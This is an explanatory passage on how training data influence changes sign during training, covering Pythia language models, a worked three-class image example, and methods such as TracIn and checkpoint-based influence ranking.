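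They also found sign changes in the Pythia language models. Very early in training, training on opening brackets (and similar marks) helped the models predict closing ones, and vice versa, but this influence soon became harmful as the models learned to tell them apart. Influence between repeated patterns in a text began to grow after about 128 training steps, kept growing for the next 30,000 and then declined.

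### Does this happen in image classifiers?

Lee and colleagues did not test image classifiers, but there is reason to expect influence to change sign less often in them. In the small network, dogs and sparrows share the target "animal". In an ordinary classifier, cat and dog are separate labels with nothing in common, so at the last layer, training on a dog image worsens the prediction for a cat image from the start.

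In a made-up example with three classes and the same features for every image, the dog image can help only if the network first makes the same mistake on both animals.

| Stage of training | Probabilities for the test cat (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities for the training dog | Influence of the dog on the cat | Influence of another cat like the test cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes both animals for trucks | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | +0.04 | +1.04 |
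| Knows they are not trucks | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Mostly tells them apart | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

The dog's influence changes sign, but it helps only weakly at first. If the network gives "cat" and "dog" equal probabilities, the dog helps only while the probability of "truck" is above about 58%. Lower layers could produce larger sign changes, since animals can share useful features there even when their labels differ.

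The closest evidence from images comes from *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025), which used a version of Kreer and colleagues' method to compare 10,000 validation images in an Inception-v1 network trained on ImageNet. The comparison showed no clear structure before training. Early in training, the images separated into animals and things, then into groups such as dogs, and later into finer groups.

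The small network would suggest this order, but Adam and colleagues compared validation images with each other, not training images with test images. Their maps of the development show which images lie close together, but not whether a link between two classes turned from helpful to harmful. Their measure does have a sign, and calculating it for the finished network took only three hours on four graphics processors. Repeating the calculation at several checkpoints and averaging the results for cats and dogs would test the order directly.

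No study from 2026 seems to have tested how influence within and between classes changes as an image classifier trains. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracks influence across 154 checkpoints of each of 18 Pythia models, and finds that literature is more influential early in training and scientific and technical text later. The CIFAR-100 work from the same year tracks the network's errors, not how much one image affects another.

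### Images that mattered early

A score computed from the finished network can miss an image that the network learned from early in training. In the table above, the other cat's influence falls from 1.04 to 0.02 because the network has almost nothing left to learn from it. The dog's influence was most harmful in the middle of training and is very small at the end. A badly fitted image that had little effect earlier could rank above both in the final scores.

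Summing scores over several checkpoints, as TracIn does, keeps some of this history. But Lee and colleagues point out that contributions with opposite signs can cancel. If an image scores +0.5 early and −0.5 later, the total is zero, the same as for an image that never had an effect. The total may be correct for the combined effect, but it doesn't show that the image had opposite effects in the two periods.

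Adding up the effects of each step also ignores how later training changes those effects. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) corrects for this by working backwards from the last training step. It takes the change that each example made to the parameters when the network trained on it and subtracts an estimate of how much later steps undid. An image used early in training keeps a high score only if its effect on the parameters lasted.

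Using only an early checkpoint has the opposite weakness. *IDSISA* (2026), a method for removing the effects of chosen training examples from a network, ranks examples by influence after only three epochs. It relies on earlier findings that networks settle most of their features in an early critical period, but doesn't verify this for its own checkpoints. The paper warns that rare classes may separate later than common ones, and that some tasks may have a longer critical period. If a network can tell animals from vehicles but not yet cats from dogs when the examples are ranked, the ranking could miss images that later help it distinguish cats from dogs.
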